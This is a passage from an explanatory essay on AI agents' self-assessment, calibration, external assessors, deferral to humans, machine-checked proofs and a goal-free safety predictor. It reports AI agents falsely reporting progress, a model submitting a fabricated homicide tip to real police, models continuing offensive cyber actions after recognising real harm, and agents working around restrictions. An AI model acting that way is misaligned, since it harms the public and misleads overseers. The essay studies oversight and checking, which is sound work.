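| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
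| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Calibration error was lower afterwards for every model, though only slightly for Terra, and discrimination improved for five of the eight. The AUROC figures are high enough to help a person with limited time decide which reports to check first. Yang and colleagues also rescaled each model's confidence using the results of other tasks, which reduced the calibration error of the final reports to between 0.09 and 0.14.

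The models were worse at tracking a task in progress. Late in a run, they overestimated the share of requirements they had met by 11 to 22 percentage points. One model that was supposed to eat bread picked up an aubergine and ate it, reporting progress after each step with at least 96% confidence. Another dropped its bread because the simulator interfered, then concluded from its empty hand that it had finished eating. The bread was visible on the floor, and the text description showed that the body was as hungry as before.

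Mistakes like these also affected the forecasts. From one turn to the next, models changed their forecast of the final result only 12.5% of the time. When they did, the new forecast was usually much better. But when a change coincided with a false report of progress, the models predicted that they would meet more of the requirements, and their forecasts became less accurate by an average of 27 points. An agent that misreads one step can therefore become more confident about the whole task.

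### When looking back helps

Agents in the simulated house judged their results better after the task than before it, whereas the software agents, if anything, did better beforehand. These findings are compatible, partly because they concern different measures. Kaddour and colleagues measured discrimination, or how well an estimate separated successful tasks from failed ones, while all eight household models improved in the accuracy of their reports. A model that always forecasts complete success and afterwards correctly lists what it failed to do becomes more accurate, even if its confidence discriminates no better. The household results on discrimination were also mixed.

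The agents also had different evidence. At the end of a household task, the agent could often see whether the television was on or the key was on the table, and it had a full record of its actions. The code reviewer was a new copy that could read the patch but not run it, so it still had to predict whether the tests would pass. In the household tasks, predicting success beforehand was also harder than judging it afterwards, because no agent could know in advance that the simulator would knock the mop out of its hand.

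If this explanation is right, looking back helps when the agent can observe the result, so software agents that can run their programs should review their work better than these agents did. Looking back would not help much with a result that appears only later or elsewhere, such as what happens to a message after the agent sends it.

### The false police tip

The murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 was a failure of this kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists it as a case of a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive,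 but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page gave no description of the perpetrator. The model could have detected this contradiction without outside answers by comparing its sentence with the page.

More importantly, the agent missed or ignored the fact that the form belonged to a real police department. It may have treated the form as an exercise, which would fit its assignment to make up example tasks, or it may have recognized that the form was real and filled it in anyway. The wording of the tip would be the same in both cases.

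A better estimate of its chance of success would not have stopped the model, because the task it had set itself was to complete the form, and it did. High confidence would have been correct, but about the wrong question, which is the problem covered by the fourth validity condition described earlier. Anderson reported that the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and said it had never reached them.

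Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs included such behaviour. The case therefore shows that an agent can make this error, but not how often agents do.

### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Researchers can test whether an agent missed a fact or disregarded it by repeating the run with the fact made clearer. Anthropic did this for a more serious group of incidents, which occurred in cybersecurity tests where it asks models to attack a practice system. It reported that when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

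By contrast, Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes a research model that at first took the internet it was using for a simulation, but treated its target as out of bounds once it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic considers the behaviour in these incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to conduct an attack.

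Better confidence estimates can help only with the first kind of failure, where the agent does not notice the problem. Suppose an agent meets 100 situations in which it ought to stop. It notices the problem in 60 and stops in half of those, or 30. It would stop in 50 if it noticed every problem but still stopped only half the time, and in 60 if it still noticed only 60 but stopped in all of them. In the rule for abstention, better self-assessment makes the confidence *c* more accurate, but an agent that behaves as if the loss from an error *L* were zero will go ahead at any level of confidence.

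Anderson reports that Anthropic classed most of the cases it disclosed in October as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that does this has often detected that something is in its way. Training can apparently reduce such behaviour. Security Affairs reports that in recreations of the cybersecurity incidents, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to about a third in the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It is unclear from this rate alone whether the newer models noticed more or stopped more often.

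The two failures can also be hard to tell apart. Anthropic distinguishes recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task, from biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue. A model that reasons this way may report high confidence that it is in a simulation because that lets it finish the task. Training it to predict whether it will complete its tasks would not correct this, since the biased conclusion helps it complete them. The outcomes used in training would also have to include whether it should have stopped.

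## Placing the check outside the predictor

An agent that reads evidence selectively so that it can finish its task is badly placed to decide whether to stop. One response is to have something else decide. Roxanne could not use her fuel gauge to test its own accuracy, but she could have checked the tank with a dipstick. Similarly, a second model, a person or a program that verifies proofs might check a learned system's outputs.

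### Assessors and deferral

Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, imagine six self-driving cars that each complete 62.5% of their journeys. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy it is. The failures of cars E and F follow no simple pattern. Someone who knows the route can plan around car A's failures even if the car gives no warning.

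Their proposal is to build an "assessor", a separate model that learns from records of past tasks and outcomes to predict whether a system will succeed at a new task. They measure a system's unpredictability by the lowest average penalty that any available assessor could achieve. With the squared penalty of the Brier score, this is

$$\min_{\hat p\,\in\,\mathcal F}\ \mathrm{E}\bigl[(\hat p-v)^2\bigr]$$

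where *v* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *p̂* is the assessor's estimate, and 𝓕 is the set of assessors that someone could build. If a car completes every journey on straight roads and none on winding ones, an assessor that knows the road can reach a penalty of 0. If the same number of failures occurred at random, the best assessor would say 62.5% every time, for a penalty of 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.23.

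An assessor can give its estimate before the system starts, and it doesn't need access to the system's inner workings. A company with four language models could use an assessor to send each task to the cheapest model likely to get it right, and to reject tasks that all four would probably get wrong.

Zhou and colleagues argue that developers should put predictability before performance, but whether they should depends on how much harm a failure does. Out of 1,000 journeys, a car with perfectly predictable failures could complete 625 and refuse the rest. A car that crashes unpredictably once in 1,000 journeys would complete 999. The predictable car is better only if a crash is worse than losing 374 journeys, which is surely true of a fatal crash but not of a scratched bumper.

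An assessor can be accurate without being useful. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, a program assigns each complaint to one of five departments at random and is right 20% of the time. They put its predictability at 20% too, but they define predictability as how often the best assessor correctly predicts whether the program is right. By that definition it should be 80%, because an assessor that always predicts failure would be right 80% of the time. That assessor would never identify a correct assignment, so assessors, like confidence scores, need to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

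If the alternative to the system's answer is an expert's answer, the expert's reliability matters too. Let *c* be the system's chance of being right on a case and *h* the expert's. With a loss *L* for a wrong answer and a cost *D* for asking the expert, the system should defer when

$$(h-c)\,L > D$$

The earlier rule for abstention is the special case in which the expert is always right. Suppose *L* is 10 and *D* is 0.5. On a clear scan, the system has a 90% chance of being right and the doctor has a 99% chance. On a blurred scan, the chances are 60% for the system and 50% for the doctor. The earlier rule would send both scans to the doctor, but the general rule sends only the clear one. "Learning to defer" is the computer science term for training a system to make this choice. A related method, in *Who Should I Trust* (2023), estimates from similar past tasks whether the person or the AI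 is more likely to be right.

An agent can also assess itself against external standards. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) divides a machine's "self-confidence" into five factors: the outcomes it expects, the quality of its planning, the quality of its model and data, how well its goals match the user's intent, and its past experience. For instance, a delivery robot could simulate its plan 1,000 times and report how often it arrives within a time limit set by a human evaluator.

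Israelsen and colleagues have developed calculations for the first two factors, expected outcomes and planning quality, but they write that the other three raise fundamental difficulties. One of these, the quality of the model, is crucial for knowing when to trust the robot. If the robot's map still shows a bridge that has collapsed, the simulated robot will cross it safely in all 1,000 simulations.

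### The regress of checkers

An assessor is also a predictor. It learned from past cases, and its estimates are valid only under certain conditions, so someone has to know when to trust it. Adding another assessor to check it raises the same question about the new one.

In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues trained a model to predict from census data whether a Californian earned more than $80,000. It was right about 80% of the time on new cases. They then trained a decision tree as an assessor to predict which of the model's answers were wrong. They balanced the tree's training data so that half the answers were wrong, and their best tree was only 66% accurate.

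Suppose this tree correctly classifies 66% of wrong answers and 66% of right ones. In 1,000 new cases, it would flag 132 of the model's 200 errors along with 272 correct answers, so two thirds of its flags would be false alarms. The tree would still be useful, since only 11% of unflagged answers would be wrong, compared with 20% overall. But the tree would be right in 66% of cases and the model in 80%, so a user who treated the tree's classification as final would be relying on the less accurate of the two.

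Defenders of assessors can reply that the assessor's task is often easier than the predictor's. Zhou and colleagues point out that we can predict whether a car will arrive safely without predicting every turn. This works when the car fails in a simple condition such as fog, but checking a diagnosis may take as much medical knowledge as making it. For the dose problems that Bastounis and colleagues studied, detecting errors is harder than solving the problems.

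A more general reply is that the system and the assessor may fail on different cases. If each fails on 10% of cases and their failures are unrelated, they fail together on only 1%. If both fail on the same unfamiliar cases, they fail together on 10%. A second model trained on similar data may therefore catch far fewer of the system's errors than its accuracy would lead one to expect.

Some experiments with several sources of advice suggest that a redundant check can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people predicting incomes were right about 71% of the time with one AI adviser and 74% with three, but adding two more gave no further benefit. The extra advisers may have repeated the others' mistakes, or people may have struggled to combine so much advice. *AI adoption by human experts* reports that physicians who saw an AI prediction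 together with a redundant signal failed to allow for the overlap between them.

New answers from outside the system can end the regress of models checking other models. If a hospital independently establishes the correct diagnoses for a random sample of cases, it can test both its classifier and the assessor on them without needing another model to judge either. The results apply only to cases like those in the sample, so the assessor still has no unconditional guarantee. It is still useful because it can be right when the classifier is wrong.

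### When people decide

If a person makes the final decision, what they see beside the prediction may affect how well they use it. Behzad and colleagues tested this with 272 people, who each judged the incomes of 40 Californians after ten practice cases. The AI was right in 32 of the 40.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, with the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
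| Prediction, with its confidence in that case | 82.5% |
| Prediction, with its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Someone who simply accepted every prediction would have scored 80%.

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for physicians from what is evidently the same experiment. They conclude that showing performance on similar past cases improved decisions, but stating overall accuracy did not. This matches the comparisons with the group that had no AI. But the group that saw accuracy on similar people scored only 1.9 points higher than the group that saw only overall accuracy, a difference that could easily be chance. Ordinary confidence scores also worked at least as well as accuracy on similar people.

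The original results don't support their further claim that the figure for similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's errors so that half came with a suitably low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who saw accuracy on similar cases had 45% lower odds of following the wrong prediction when the figure was low, and 88% higher odds when it was high. Confidence scores had the same two effects, and the two formats did not differ significantly. People apparently used the figures sensibly, which helped when the figures were informative and hurt when they were misleading.

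An explanation might help people notice errors they would miss with a number. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT, a US law school admission test. In both experiments, each group had 20 people, and each participant answered ten questions, six of which the AI got right.

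| | With explanation | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: accepted correct predictions | 84.2% | 75.8% |
| Puzzles: corrected wrong predictions | 16.2% | 37.5% |
| LSAT: accepted correct predictions | 89.2% | 55.0% |
| LSAT: corrected wrong predictions | 47.5% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, people corrected 30 of 80 errors when they saw the AI's probabilities for the possible answers, compared with 13 of 80 when they saw an explanation. The difference across all four groups with AI help was not statistically significant (*p* = .055). The probability and explanation groups also saw predictions from different AI models, so one group's errors may have been easier to spot.

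On the LSAT, where one model supplied both the explanations and the probabilities, people who saw explanations got 72.5% of questions right, compared with 47.0% for people who saw probabilities and 60% for the AI alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. A reader can check a claim about an argument against the passage, but has to translate a verbal description of a visual pattern back into shapes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) similarly argues that explanations help when they make checking easier. The probabilities were also less informative on the LSAT, because the model often gave wrong answers very high probabilities.

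Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if a rule had chosen between the AI's answer and the person's. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI's top probability was far enough above its second, and otherwise used the answer the person gave after seeing the probabilities. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors than people did (31.2% instead of 37.5%), but it would have kept more of the AI's correct answers (95.0% instead of 75.8%). The whole gain came from keeping correct answers that people overrode, much as clinicians overrode a formula too often. The researchers devised this comparison after the responses had been collected, so the rule still needs to be tested on new ones.

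Reducing people's reliance on AI is therefore not enough. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje and colleagues (2026) found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively could reduce over-reliance, but people then also ignored correct advice more often.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which a less accurate AI could be the better adviser if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones well. Suppose a person is right 55% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. If the AI is also right 55% of the time but always signals its errors, the person can use their own answer in the other 45% of cases. Together they would be right in 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55, or about 80%, of cases. If the AI is instead right 66% of the time but always equally confident, the person can do no better than 66%, by accepting every answer.

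### Outputs that carry their own check

Someone who can check an explanation against the passage it explains doesn't need to trust its author. Machine-checked proofs take this much further. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the proof came from a system that is usually wrong. The kernel could have a bug, but it is far simpler than a language model, and other people can write independent checkers for the same proofs.

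In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof showed that solutions to the equations can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite, and it settled one of the Millennium Prize problems. Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. Because a computer checked the proof, people can accept the result without knowing how well calibrated those agents were.

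The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. OpenAI's theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, as the official prize problem does. Leaving out the technical conditions, it has the form

$$\text{there are a starting flow } u_0 \text{ and a force } f \text{ for which the solution blows up}$$

Someone might instead want to know whether a fluid can blow up without any outside force (*f* = 0). A proof that it can would also prove OpenAI's theorem, because zero is a smooth force, but OpenAI's theorem does not settle the unforced case. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) describes a heavily AI-assisted proof of the unforced version, which the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released that month and which also has a computer-checkable form. Both theorems are correct, but a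 kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one a reader wanted proved.

Here the difference was easy to see, but a formal statement can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. If its assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the kernel will accept a valid proof of a useless theorem. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero by convention, so a formula may not mean what its author intended. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually much less work than reading the proof, which may run to many thousands of lines.

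Other outputs can be checked this way if a computation can settle whether they are right. A system that factors large numbers can be wrong nearly every time and still be useful, because anyone can check its answer by multiplying the factors. A program can check a school timetable for clashes. Software tests cover only some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. The proof shows that the software is right only if the specification describes what the users want.

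A diagnosis of pneumonia is different because it depends on a fact about the patient. Checking it, like checking most other predictions about the world, requires answers from outside the predictor.

Engineers can prove useful limits on what an agent does, even if they can't prove that the agent is right. For example, they could prove that an agent's software can never delete files outside one folder. The agent might still delete the wrong files inside that folder, but users would no longer depend on the agent's confidence to protect the files elsewhere.

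### A predictor without goals

Where no proof is available, a predictor with no incentive to mislead would help as a checker. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that such a predictor is possible and could be a safe component of larger systems. It would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed collection of data. If an agent proposed an action, the predictor would estimate the chance of specified harms, and surrounding software would block the action if the added risk was too high.

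The design separates facts from claims. If a website states that the Earth is flat, the training data record only that the website stated it. The predictor separately estimates the probability that the Earth is flat by weighing all the evidence. This is meant to prevent it from imitating what people say, including about their own goals. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that sorts facts from claims must achieve, but they do not yet provide an algorithm for it.

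Their safety argument rests on four stated assumptions:

1. Nothing in training rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions.
2. Among predictors that fit the training objective about equally well, only a tiny share are dangerous before training.
3. Training does not greatly increase that share by accident.
4. The data and the starting probabilities are neutral, so nobody has chosen them to steer events.

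Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of fit, and *C* the largest factor by which training increases that share. Bengio and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, which are unlikely to arise by chance. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards such coordination.

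A critic could answer that training often produces abilities that would almost never arise by chance. The main question is whether learning to predict well could itself favour internal goals, even though nobody rewards their effects. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor with hidden goals would still need to make a rare pattern of errors to cause serious harm. This is a plausible reason to expect *C* and *R* to be small, but the theorem itself does not establish that they are.

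Another objection is that a network's outputs might not match what it represents internally. The design addresses this by having the system write out intermediate statements, whose probabilities must be consistent with its conclusion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because some internal representations may be impossible to put into words.

Predictions can also change what they predict, as they did with the adversary who controlled the snow. In this design, the predictor treats the release of a forecast as an event whose effects it can estimate. The surrounding software then looks for a forecast that would remain accurate after release. If none exists, as in the snow example, the software can choose the one that comes closest.

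Even if all these replies succeed, the guarantee covers hidden goals, not ordinary mistakes. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers follow from its data and starting assumptions and are not influenced by the effects those answers would have. Their guarantee excludes harm from honest errors caused by too little data or computing power, and they leave open whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant dangers. At Thule, an honest predictor with no information about how the radar would respond to the moon could still have reported an attack.
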